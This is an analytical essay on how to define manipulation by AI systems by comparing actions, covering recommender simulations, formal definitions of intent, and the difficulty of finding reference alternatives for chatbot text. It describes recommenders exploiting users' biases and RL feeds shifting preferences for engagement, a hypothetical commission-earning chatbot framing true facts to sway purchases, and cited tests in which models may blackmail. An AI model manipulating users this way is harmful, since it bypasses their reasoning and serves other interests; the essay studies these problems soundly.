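# Defining manipulation when an AI's actions are open-ended text

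## What an action-based definition of manipulation compares

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person believes, feels or chooses, and in everyday speech the word implies blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with ten tactics that one person might use on another, including charm, exaggeration, guilt and nagging. Software now recommends videos and answers questions about money and health, so researchers want a definition exact enough to test a system against. Many of the formal proposals are action-based, meaning they classify an action as manipulative by comparing its effect on a person with the effects of other actions the system could have taken. A recommender picks the next video or post from a list, so its other possible actions are the other items on the list. A language model, the kind of system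 behind a chatbot, can write any text, so the comparison is much harder to set up.

Philosophers usually define manipulation by contrast with rational persuasion and coercion, and it is supposed to be neither. Rational persuasion offers a person reasons and leaves her to weigh them. Coercion leaves her judgement intact but reduces her options, typically with a threat. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds deception as another related concept. AI developers have adopted much of this scheme. When Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used "rational persuasion" only for influence whose evidence withstands the target's own scrutiny. They used "manipulation" for influence that deliberately bypasses or degrades the target's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting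 facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and philosophers still dispute whether manipulation must bypass reason.

People are exploitable in this way mostly because of bounded rationality. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can compute the best choice, with one whose information and computing power are limited. The term now covers many theories, but here it means the predictable ways in which people's choices depart from what they would choose with unlimited time, attention and reasoning. Predictability matters because an influencer can only use an error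 that she can anticipate.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a ninety-year-old patient who insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile. The doctor could tell her that 90 percent of patients survive it. He tells her instead that 10 percent do not, and she decides against it. Both statements are true and give the same information. Gorin still finds it plausible that the doctor manipulated her, but he explicitly assumes that she would have gone on demanding the treatment had the doctor used the other wording, so the verdict depends on an action that the doctor did not take.

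### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

A definition of manipulation can rest on things other than comparison. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) surveyed earlier accounts and found that they vary along four axes.

On the axis of incentives, a system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its reward during training. For instance, a recommender rewarded for engagement may do better if its users become easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A badly trained system may never act on its incentive, and a randomly initialised one could, by an unlikely chance, behave very manipulatively without one. They still expect a significant portion of learned manipulation to come from training incentives, which makes incentives more useful for preventing manipulation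 than for defining it.

In their sense, a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. A definition without this axis would count accidents as manipulation, such as when a system trying out actions at random does something covert and harmful once. Including intent requires a way to measure it, and nobody has agreed on one, although formal definitions of intent exist.

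Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is a likely precondition of manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence and assents to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and does not assent has been coerced. But some ordinary manipulation is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to accounts based on hidden influence with the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides nothing. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. Few people who use a chatbot know how its developer trained it or how it arrives at an answer, so a loose definition would make nearly every reply covert.

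The remaining axis is harm. On the usual counterfactual reading, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, but somebody has to decide which changes in a person are bad. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia, and people can reasonably disagree about whether this wrongs anyone. Akbulut and colleagues address this difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of harm. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the target's deliberation, but does outcome harm only if the attempt works and the result goes against her interests.

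Carroll and colleagues argue against counting every intentional influence as manipulation, even as a precaution. Their example is a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises, which must change what students believe to be useful. If nearly every system that deals with people influences them, a definition must distinguish manipulation from other influence, and comparing actions is an obvious way to try. The ordinary meaning of the word also suggests a comparison. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes the manipulated party as someone tricked into doing what they otherwise would not do, which can't be judged without specifying what else might have happened.

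### A template in two parts

No single paper states the template that follows. It combines pieces of several definitions for the sake of exposition. Let *a* be the action that the system took, which for a chatbot is an utterance, and let P(choice | *a*) be the probability that a person makes some particular choice after it. The assumed probabilities of each choice after each action make up the response model. The effect of the action is then

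E(*a*) = P(choice | *a*) − P(choice | *a*0)

where *a*0 is the reference utterance, the utterance (or silence) against which one measures the effect of the actual one.

Experimenters already measure something like E. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either chatted with a model that was pushing one side or, in the control group, flipped through static information cards. Afterwards they rated the belief again and faced tasks that asked them to commit themselves, in one case with money. The control condition corresponds to *a*0. The cards also favoured one side, which was defensible because the study asked what the conversation added. The researchers call the measured quantity "persuasive efficacy", which fits because a change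 of mind after a chat can come from good arguments, tricks or both. They also counted manipulative cues in the model's messages, and how often the model used them did not consistently predict how far people moved. So a large E is weak evidence of manipulation on its own.

The other half of the template tries to separate the tricks from the arguments:

D(*a*) = P(choice | *a*) − P\*(choice | *a*)

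Here P\* is the response of an error-free reader, an imagined user who has the same tastes as the real one but draws only the conclusions that the utterance supports. D is the exploitation. It derives from a definition that Gorman and Armstrong (2022) used for a simulated video recommender in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. They split a person into her preferences and a "planner" that turns those preferences into behaviour, and defined irrationality as the planner's deviation from a perfectly rational one. D applies the same idea to one choice after one utterance. Sound evidence that both readers understand affects their choices in the same way, so E can be large while D is zero.

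D is better at catching trickery than pressure. Suppose a friend makes clear he will sulk for a week unless he gets his way. The sulking would be unpleasant, and an error-free person who values the friendship would take that into account too, so she might give in just as often as anyone else. D would then be close to zero for something most people would call manipulative. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early attempt at a definition for language models, avoids this by listing pressure as a separate condition, in which the person faces a penalty from the agent for not doing what the agent says. The template has no such condition, so a definition built on D alone is narrower than the everyday meaning of "manipulation".

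### The Fund B example

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot about Fund B, a risky investment fund that made money in eight of the last ten years and lost money in the other two. The chatbot can give one of five answers, each of which leads a different share of users to choose the fund.

| Label | The chatbot's answer | Share choosing Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | "Fund B made money in 8 of the last 10 years." | 0.60 |
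| u2 | "Fund B lost money in 2 of the last 10 years." | 0.40 |
| u3 | Both sentences | 0.50 |
| u4 | No answer | 0.45 |
| u5 | "Everyone is moving into Fund B, and you will regret missing it." | 0.70 |

The numbers are made up, and the example assumes that the shares in the response model are known exactly. But Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between domains and between countries, so shares measured on American investors might be wrong for Indian ones.

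Because the fund never broke even, u1 and u2 state the same fact. They have the same content, which is the information an utterance gives about the matter under discussion. They differ only in framing, which is the choice among wordings that give the same information. A third feature, tone, is the manner of an utterance, such as its warmth, urgency or confidence, and u5 conveys mostly tone.

Now suppose that the error-free reader chooses the fund with probability 0.50 after u1 and also after u2. The two values have to match, since the information does. They come to 0.50, rather than 0 or 1, because users differ in their taste for risk and about half of them would want this fund with its record properly understood. Then

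D(u1) = 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10

D(u2) = 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10

With u1, ten more users in every hundred buy than the record supports, and with u2, ten fewer do. The negative D for u2 does not rule out manipulation, because D depends on which choice it measures. If the choice is "stay out of Fund B", the shares for u2 become 0.60 and 0.50, and the exploitation is +0.10. A chatbot that earns commission from Fund B could benefit from u1, and one that earns it from a rival fund could benefit from u2, without either saying anything false.

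E also requires choosing a baseline. E(u1) is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 relative to no answer, and 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 relative to both sentences together. Subtracting the 0.10 of exploitation from the 0.15 leaves 0.05, which can be credited to honest information only if the users who got no answer were free of error to begin with. The example doesn't guarantee this. They may arrive with an exaggerated fear of risky funds, in which case part of the 0.05 is one mistake cancelling another.

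D depends on the information in the utterance, not on *a*0, because that information is all the error-free reader has. The information is easy to identify for u1 and u2, and both can go into a single meaning class, a group of texts treated as one action because they convey the same thing for the purpose at hand. But u5 is ambiguous. "Everyone is moving into Fund B" could be a factual claim about other investors, which a careful reader might learn something from if it were true, or it could be sales talk that she should ignore. Her probability of buying differs between the two readings, so D(u5) has no value until someone decides which reading to use.

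Some definitions also depend on whether *a* was the best action available, so they need the alternative set A, the actions the system could have taken instead. Suppose the chatbot could give only u1 or u2. Either answer would tilt the user by 0.10 in one direction or the other, so it would be hard to blame the chatbot for not giving a neutral one. If it could also give u3, after which users buy at exactly the error-free rate, then choosing u1 would seem to need justification, even though u1 itself is unchanged.

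Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, have made a similar point about doctors. A doctor must report either survival or mortality, or put one of them first, so they conclude that choosing a frame on purpose is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for the same job out of the door to make the rival late for an interview. This is a good reply, but it relies on the man's intent. A definition that compares actions and ignores intent cannot use it, so its verdict must depend on what is in A.

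The contents of A depend on the kind of system. Gorman and Armstrong gave their recommender 1,000 videos a day to choose from, so the set was part of the problem's setup. A system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and their recommender's policy was to pick the video the user was most likely to watch to the end. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over texts, given the conversation so far, and the five answers in the table are five of the texts it could have written.

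## How recommender models use a finite list of items

Two recommender simulations from 2022 show the comparison in its easiest setting. In both, a system picks from a fixed range of content, and the researchers know the simulated users' preferences exactly because they set them. Gorman and Armstrong compare single videos by their value to a viewer whose tastes never change. The other simulation compares whole feeds by how they change the viewer's tastes.

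### Choosing one video from 1,000

Gorman and Armstrong describe each video with ten numbers between 0 and 1. Five of them cover features a person might value, such as genre, storyline and characters. The other five cover tricks, such as cliffhangers and listicles. Each user has ten matching numbers, which give her taste for each valued feature and her susceptibility to each trick. Let dR² be the squared distance between the video and the user on the valued features (the five differences, squared and added up), and let dp² be the same for the tricks. The chance that she watches the video to the end is

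P(full watch) = exp(−dR² − dp²)

A video that fits her on all ten numbers is certain to hold her, and any mismatch lowers the chance. What she gets out of watching depends on her preferences alone:

reward = 10 − 100 dR²

Whatever else she might do with the time is worth 0. So a video improves her day only if dR² is below 0.10.

Here are two invented videos from the same day's list:

| Video | dR² | dp² | Chance of a full watch | Reward if she watches |
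|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +5 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.84 | −5 |

The recommender earns 1 for each video watched to the end and 0 otherwise, so it shows B. A would have been better for her than either B or no video. An error-free user would finish A and skip B, so the exploitation D is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 for B and 0.70 − 1 = −0.30 for A. (Gorman and Armstrong don't do this calculation, but it follows from their definition of irrationality.) The negative figure for A means that her errors also make her miss some videos worth watching.

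The paper tests five recommenders on 150 simulated users and averages the results. Four of them tried to pick the video the user was most likely to watch in full. One of these started with no information about the user, one had her preferences, one had her susceptibilities, and one had both. A recommender that lacked some of this information generated a thousand random possible users, weighted each by how well it fitted the videos the real user had finished or abandoned, and picked the video with the highest weighted chance of a full watch. The fifth recommender, which the paper calls "aligned", always showed the video closest to the user's preferences.

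The fully informed recommender got a full watch about 77 percent of the time, and the user's average reward was about −2.4. The aligned recommender got a full watch about 46 percent of the time, and the user's average reward was about +3.

A rough calculation explains the −2.4. A 77 percent chance of watching corresponds to a total distance of about 0.26, since exp(−0.26) is 0.77. Preferences and tricks enter the formula in the same way, so about half of that distance, 0.13, is mismatch with her preferences. Each watched video is then worth 10 − 13 = −3, which averages −2.3 at a 77 percent chance of watching. The result is negative because the recommender looks for a good fit across ten features when only five of them benefit the user, not because it seeks out bad videos.

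Whether the recommender leaves its users better or worse off depends on the number 10, which sets how a video compares with the rest of a user's life. If Gorman and Armstrong had chosen 15, the same recommender would have left its users slightly better off, though still worse off than the aligned one did. The constant sets the reference point, and it could not have been derived from the viewing data.

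The two half-informed recommenders again got equal watch rates because the formula is symmetric, so watch rates alone could not distinguish them. But their users fared differently. The system given the user's preferences did the least harm of the four that optimized for full watches, and it became more harmful as it learned her weaknesses. The system given her weaknesses exploited them as much as it could at first, then became less harmful as it learned what she liked.

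The same is true of individual videos. If the two distances for video A are swapped, so that dR² is 0.30 and dp² is 0.05, the chance of a full watch is still 0.70, but the reward falls from +5 to −20. Gorman and Armstrong had reason to expect this because they rely on an earlier proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's behaviour does not determine her preferences, since different combinations of preferences and irrationalities can produce the same behaviour. Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore requires what they call normative assumptions. In the simulation, that assumption is the decision to classify storylines as preferences and cliffhangers as tricks, although many people like cliffhangers.

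Real clicks have the same problem. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment that compared clicks on links with users' ratings and found what its researchers called "negative engagement", where people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A recommender that maximised clicks would have encouraged these clicks.

### A feed that changes its users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences change, unlike Gorman and Armstrong's users, who can be exploited but never altered. At each step, the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the user chooses one. The slate also alters her preferences before the next step. Preferences and items are both vectors, and her engagement with an item is their dot product. In the experiments, both are points on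 a circle, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when an item matches her taste exactly and −1 when it is opposite. The slate is a mixture of content types in some proportion, and she is more likely to choose a type that is common in the slate or close to her taste.

The simulated users start with tastes clustered around 130 degrees. They tend to adopt preferences they expect the coming feeds to satisfy, and they expect those feeds to look like whatever was most common in the last one. Carroll and colleagues also made users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80 degrees and, more strongly, near 270 degrees. Less erratic users are easier to keep engaged, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving users' tastes into either region.

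Which movements are bad? Carroll and colleagues decline to say directly. They name some preference shifts that they are fairly willing to trust, call them "safe", and flag a recommender whose effects differ much from these. The difference is

distance = Σ E[ x·u − x·u(safe) ]

summed over the steps, where x is the item the user chose, u is her preference at the time, and u(safe) is the preference she would have had under a safe shift. In words, it is how much she enjoys what she is choosing now, minus how much her other self would have enjoyed it.

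Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130 degrees to 270, and she picks an item at 270, giving an engagement of 1. Under her starting preferences, 140 degrees away, the same item would have scored −0.77. The step therefore adds 1.77, the difference between the two scores, to the distance, although an ordinary engagement measure would record a perfect match.

Carroll and colleagues use a user's starting preferences as one of two references, but they call this reference very crude. People change their minds without any help from a recommender, and a system that only minimised the distance from those preferences would try to keep everyone exactly as they were. So they add a second reference, natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the changes a user would undergo if she were "omniscient", with direct access to all the content and the ability to take it in, instead of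 seeing only a small, biased slate. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they approximate her with a user of a random recommender, whose slates have the same mixture of content as the whole library.

The approximation removes the recommender's choices but does not give the user any more capacity to process what she sees. It also lets whoever filled the library influence her preferences. In the simulation, the library is spread evenly around the circle, so no type of content is more common than another. If most of a real library were celebrity gossip, random slates would be mostly gossip too, and users who adapt to their feeds would adapt to gossip. Even in the simulation, the random feed changes people's preferences, which spread out and drift towards one of the two regions that Carroll and colleagues built in, while the engagement-seeking recommenders push them towards the other.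 "Natural" here describes how the preferences of a particular set of simulated people change when they see random items from a particular library.

Carroll and colleagues trained a system with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, here the engagement over a whole sequence of slates. They compared it with a "myopic" system that maximised engagement only at the next step. To make training easier, they restricted both to six slates, each a broad hump of content centred on a different part of the circle. The random recommender's evenly mixed slate is not one of the six. The reference therefore does not have to be in the alternative set, and a system can be judged against a feed that it could not have shown in any single step.

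They then trained penalized versions of both systems, whose reward also counted how well the chosen items would have suited the user's starting preferences and her random-feed preferences. The original reward and the two added terms had equal weight. The results below come from what they call oracle conditions, where training and evaluation both use the true rules for how the simulated users change. Each figure is a total over a user's sequence of choices, averaged over 1,000 sequences.

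| Engagement judged by | Myopic, no penalty | RL, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | RL, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the user's current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| her starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| her random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| all three, summed | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized RL scores highest on ordinary engagement and lowest on every other measure. Its users are content, but earlier they would on balance have slightly disliked what they now choose. The penalty raises the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 but reduces engagement by about 30 percent.

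The penalized RL system's score of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the system was trained to maximise exactly that sum. A high score shows that the training worked, but not that the sum is the right thing to want. The plots of users' preferences are better evidence, since they show that the penalized system left people's preferences much nearer to both references. Carroll and colleagues also admit that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, which may not happen in real settings.

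The table also shows a negative "distance" from the starting preferences under penalized RL, because the chosen items score 6.21 under those preferences and 5.28 under the current ones. The measure is how much better the feed suits the user as she has become than as she would have been, so it is not a distance in the geometric sense. It penalizes a feed only for suiting the changed user better.

A real platform would have no oracle, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer preferences from 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices, and used it in place of the true rules. The learned model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalized RL system trained on it, giving a sum of 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized system was accurate, at 15.15 against a true sum of 15.52.

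### Why a list makes the comparison possible

In both simulations, the items exist before the system acts. The recommender only chooses which to show, so the alternatives to video B are the other 999 videos that day. Because the list is finite, a program can calculate the chance of a full watch for every video, then find the video with the highest chance and the one the user would have liked best. The claim that the system could have done better by her then has a definite meaning, because it refers to a particular video the system did not show.

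A random pick is also meaningful, because drawing one of the 1,000 videos with equal probability, or filling a slate in the same proportions as the library, produces a feed that a person could use. The feed might be dull, but it works as a reference because no one selected it with that person in mind.

The modeller has to supply the remaining information. Gorman and Armstrong do this by labelling each feature as a preference or a trick. Carroll and colleagues don't label anything as a trick, but they assume a known choice model, which is a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item. They argue that without it, inferring preferences from choices seems too difficult because the preferences are hidden. Their system predicted preferences about as well with a somewhat wrong choice model, but larger errors in the model made its predictions worse. Errors in the choice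 model also made the system worse at predicting users' choices. A real platform could observe that, so it would have at least some way to notice a bad assumption.

That is an advantage over the labels in the video model. But a formula can predict choices perfectly without showing whether a given choice reflects taste or weakness. Carroll and colleagues treat whatever drives the user's choice at the moment as her preference, and acknowledge that this does not capture long-term preferences well. A habit of clicking on outrage would count as a taste for it. Their penalty would miss the habit if she arrived with it and would have kept it under the random feed, because her current preferences would then match both references.

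### Which feed counts as neutral

Even with a closed list, people disagree about the reference. In the later survey, Carroll and colleagues suggest that the absence of a recommender could mean random recommendations, a feed in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. They see no value-free way to choose. Natural shifts might make users more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarized, and defining those shifts as safe is a value judgment.

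Whether a platform is judged to push a topic on its users or shield them from it can depend on the baseline. Suppose that on election day 30 percent of the posts in a platform's ranked feed are about politics, compared with 10 percent in a random sample of its archive, 50 percent among its newest posts, and 40 percent in a rival's feed. The platform pushes politics on its users relative to the archive, but shields them from it relative to the newest posts or the rival's feed. If the baseline is no platform at all, there is no share to compare, only what people would have done instead.

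Lawyers and regulators face the same problem with the term "amplification". Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, doubted that the word belonged in legislation, because its meaning is not always clear. In *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), they listed three common readings of it: a comparison with some other algorithm that might have been used, distribution of any kind, and a lack of user agency. Only the first needs a reference feed, and it raises the question of which feed to use.

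A proposed American law, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, listed permitted ways to sort posts, such as by date or by average user rating. Platforms that used them would have kept their immunity from liability. Stray (2022), in *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, asked which of these orders was neutral. Sorting by date favours people who post often, and sorting by rating favours whatever the earliest raters liked. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a European group that studies disinformation, still described algorithmic amplification as poorly defined and inconsistently documented across academia, civil society and industry.

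Carroll returned to the problem in a more general setting with Foote and other colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They point out that influence must be defined relative to a baseline, and they use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences someone if her preferences would evolve differently under it than under inaction. This baseline is simpler than a random feed because it doesn't depend on a library of items, but it requires that doing nothing be a possible action with a clear meaning. Users in the 2022 simulation had to pick something from every slate, so they could not log off. Carroll and colleagues called that unrealistic at the time and suggested adding a "nothing" option.

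The 2024 paper also explains a problem with judging a system by a person's starting preferences. In one example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently never wants to see them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would always want to see them. If the system first met Bob before his conversion, his starting preferences imply that it should leave him alone. If it first met him afterwards, they imply that it should keep showing him conspiracy theories, and use more of them to convert him again if he stopped believing. The reference preferences therefore depend on when record-keeping began.

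In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would be miserable as one. A system that serves his starting preferences encourages him to write, which turns him into someone who hates his life. The natural-shift reference gives the same result, because Derek would still want to be a poet without the system. Both references therefore reward the system for changing him, although they were meant to discourage systems from changing people.

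Carroll and colleagues tried a stricter rule, which permits only policies that don't change how preferences would naturally evolve. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing, which is safe but not very useful in a recommender. They also found that they could make the influence look desirable by changing an example's story while keeping every number the same. If the example involved mathematics instead of conspiracy theories, and a reluctant pupil who comes to love the subject instead of Bob, few people would want the system to stop.

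## What replaces the list of alternatives when the action is text

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. A text of 100 tokens, about one paragraph, can therefore take 50,000^100 forms, or roughly 10^470. A program could score all 1,000 alternatives the video recommender had each day, but no program can score 10^470 texts.

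Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so a uniform random reference is useless. A user can still watch a random video, but a random string of 100 tokens is a jumble of word fragments, and her reaction to it shows only what she does when her chatbot breaks down. In the Fund B example she would probably treat it as no answer, so comparing with random text would amount to comparing with silence. Excluding the gibberish would still leave too many texts to work with. If only one string in 10^100 made sense, 10^370 sensible texts would remain.

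### Better answers and extra paraphrases

Suppose a definition calls an answer manipulative whenever the system could have given one that left the user closer to the error-free rate. This rule is strict but usable when the system chooses among 1,000 videos. With open text, an answer whose exploitation D is 0.003 would be manipulative because some other answer has a D of 0.002, and that answer would be manipulative because another has an even lower D. Every answer would count as manipulative except the one with the lowest D, which nobody could find.

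Adding a margin would help, so that the definition condemns an answer only if some alternative's D is at least 0.05 lower. But a chatbot that can write anything can usually write something with a D close to zero, so the test becomes little more than checking whether the answer's D is above 0.05, and the set of alternatives no longer affects which answers are condemned. The set mattered when the chatbot could give only u1 ("made money in 8 of the last 10 years") or u2 ("lost money in 2"), because a speaker with no neutral option had an excuse, which a language model almost never has.

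Comparing u1 with the set's average instead of its best member has a different problem, which is that the average depends on how many paraphrases the set contains. The mean share of users who choose the fund after u1 and u2 is (0.60 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.50, so u1 is 0.10 above average. Now add three paraphrases of u1, such as "In 8 of the last 10 years, Fund B was profitable", and suppose each leads the same share of users, 0.60, to choose the fund. The mean becomes (4 × 0.60 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.56, so u1 is only 0.04 above average, even though neither u1 nor its readers have changed. Adding enough paraphrases of u1 or u2 can move the average almost anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60.

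*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) deals with the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons between responses. Exact copies are easy to handle by pooling their data. But a language model rarely produces the same response twice, so the realistic case is "approximate clones", such as two responses that differ only in swapping one adjective for a synonym. The paper reports that no way of cleaning the data beforehand makes the standard estimation method robust to these.

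### Formal definitions of intent also need alternatives

The leading formal definitions of intent also compare actions, so defining manipulation by what the system intended does not avoid these problems.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with blame. For an action *a* and an alternative *a*′, they measure how much more likely *a* makes the bad outcome:

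δ(*a*, *a*′) = max(0, P(outcome | *a*) − P(outcome | *a*′))

They multiply this by a factor that shrinks if *a*′ would have cost the agent more than *a*, and take the largest result over every *a*′ the agent could have chosen. The cost factor covers cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people blame Bob for Tom's death, although his choice decided whether Tom died.

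Suppose the outcome is "the user buys Fund B" and costs are ignored. Among the five answers in the earlier example, the balanced answer u3 gets a blame of 0.10, because the share of users who buy is 0.50 after u3 and would have been 0.40 after u2. If the chatbot can write any text, it could also have claimed falsely that regulators closed the fund this morning. If only 0.02 of users would buy after reading that, the blame for u3 rises to 0.48, because the chatbot could have told this lie and didn't.

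The modeller can repair this by giving dishonesty a cost, which discounts the lie's contribution by a factor of (N − extra cost) / N, where N is a number larger than any action's cost. If the lie's extra cost is 9 and N is 10, the lie contributes only 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048, and the blame for u3 returns to 0.10. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had in mind costs like effort, time and danger, and lying takes a chatbot no extra effort. They also admit that how much to discount is somewhat subjective. So someone still has to solve the original problem of deciding which texts are unreasonable alternatives before the formula gives a sensible answer.

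Their definition of an intended action is stricter. The agent must have had at least two options and chosen one with the highest expected utility. A chatbot that samples its replies would almost never produce the best of 10^470 possible texts, so under this definition it would hardly ever intend to say what it said.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intended outcomes with a counterfactual test. An agent acted to get an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed whatever the agent did, some other action would have been at least as good as the one it took. More exactly, the intended outcomes are the smallest set for which this holds. The other action must come from a "reference set". Earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and others used all other actions, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why that can go wrong.

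Their example is a philanthropist called Daniel, who gains one unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and loses one unit in overhead for running any program. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a utility of 8. Program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a utility of 6. He picks program 1, and intuitively he intends to support both schools and clinics. But if someone else guaranteed the 5 schools, program 2 would give him 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch. Guaranteeing the 4 clinics would not make him switch. Comparing program 1 with all alternatives therefore implies that he intends to support only schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the comparison implies that he intends to support both, because he would do nothing only if both were guaranteed.

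The choice of reference set also changes the verdict in other cases. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a second job that pays the same and would please his parents instead. A chatbot that earns commission and gives answer u1 has the same structure. It intends both to answer the question and to raise sales if the alternative is silence, but only to raise sales if the alternative is u3, which would also have answered the question. A definition of manipulation needs the second verdict, which depends on including u3 in the set.

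Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the default action, the socially expected one and the morally best one in the reference set, and accept that people may disagree about which those are. They also mention that the set of possible actions can be large, so a small reference set takes less computation. The computing time for their blame measure grows with the number of possible actions, so a short list is the only option for free text.

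Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, works from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

1. It could have chosen another action.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. It can foresee that its action may cause the result.
4. It either aims at the result or had other actions available that it foresaw as less likely to cause it.

The first condition and the second half of the fourth require a set of alternatives. Ashton defends the fourth condition as a description of what courts do when they can't directly observe what the accused was thinking. If someone aims a gun he knows is loaded at another person's head and fires, the court infers that he meant harm. The inference works because he was choosing between firing and not firing.

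With text, both conditions are almost always true. Some other text would always have made a purchase less likely, so a chatbot that gives the balanced answer u3 "directly intends" every purchase that follows. Ashton recognizes a version of this risk in the example of a car that would never leave the garage if it always chose the action least likely to cause a crash. The first half of the fourth condition avoids the comparison with other texts, but only if someone can find out what the system aims at.

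Later work changes other parts of the definition. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton adds side effects that the agent foresees but does not want, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. The extension does not require knowledge of the actor's utility function, but the two accounts it extends are counterfactual. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intent using the agent's own model of the world, and argues that this definition meets several of Ashton's requirements that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's does not. One is that an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely.

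### Sampling alternatives from a policy

The simplest repair is to let a language model supply the alternatives. Give the model the conversation so far, sample a few hundred replies, estimate the share of users who would choose the fund after each one, and average. The result replaces the reference utterance in the template:

E(*a*) = P(choice | *a*) − average of P(choice | *a*′) over replies *a*′ sampled from the policy

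This gets rid of the gibberish, because a trained model rarely writes any. It also handles paraphrases better than counting does. If the policy gives u1 half the time and u2 the other half, the average is 0.50 whether it uses one wording for u1 or four. Paraphrases matter only if they change how often the policy expresses each message.

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the best evidence for sampling comes from research on which sentences in it affect the result. Earlier studies edited the text by hand. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared hand-written edits with replacements that the model generated at the same point. They used test scenarios in which a model may blackmail someone or expose private information, and inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern.

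Hand-written sentences had almost no effect on whether the model went through with blackmail or whistleblowing, and neither did sentences copied from other models. The model's own resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they cut these behaviors by as much as 100 percent. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 percent of hand-written insertions had no effect on the text around them, compared with 11.4 percent of resampled ones. The model often ignored or quickly overwrote sentences that didn't fit.

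So an alternative that the system would never have produced can be a misleading comparison. But the reader in this experiment was the model itself, which is sensitive to text it would not have written. A person reading about Fund B doesn't know which sentences the chatbot was likely to produce, and a hand-written answer might affect her as much as a sampled one. The finding supports sampling more as a way to learn what the system would otherwise have said than as a way to learn how users would have responded.

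The users' responses are the harder part. Sampling 500 replies takes little compute, but the user saw only one of them, so the response model has to predict what she would have done after the other 499. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) has the same gap in a setting where a user gives an instruction to an AI agent, the agent acts on an external system, and the question is what would have happened if the user had worded the instruction differently. A language model can generate the new actions, but the method needs a simulator to work out how the environment would have responded, and for a chatbot the environment is a person.

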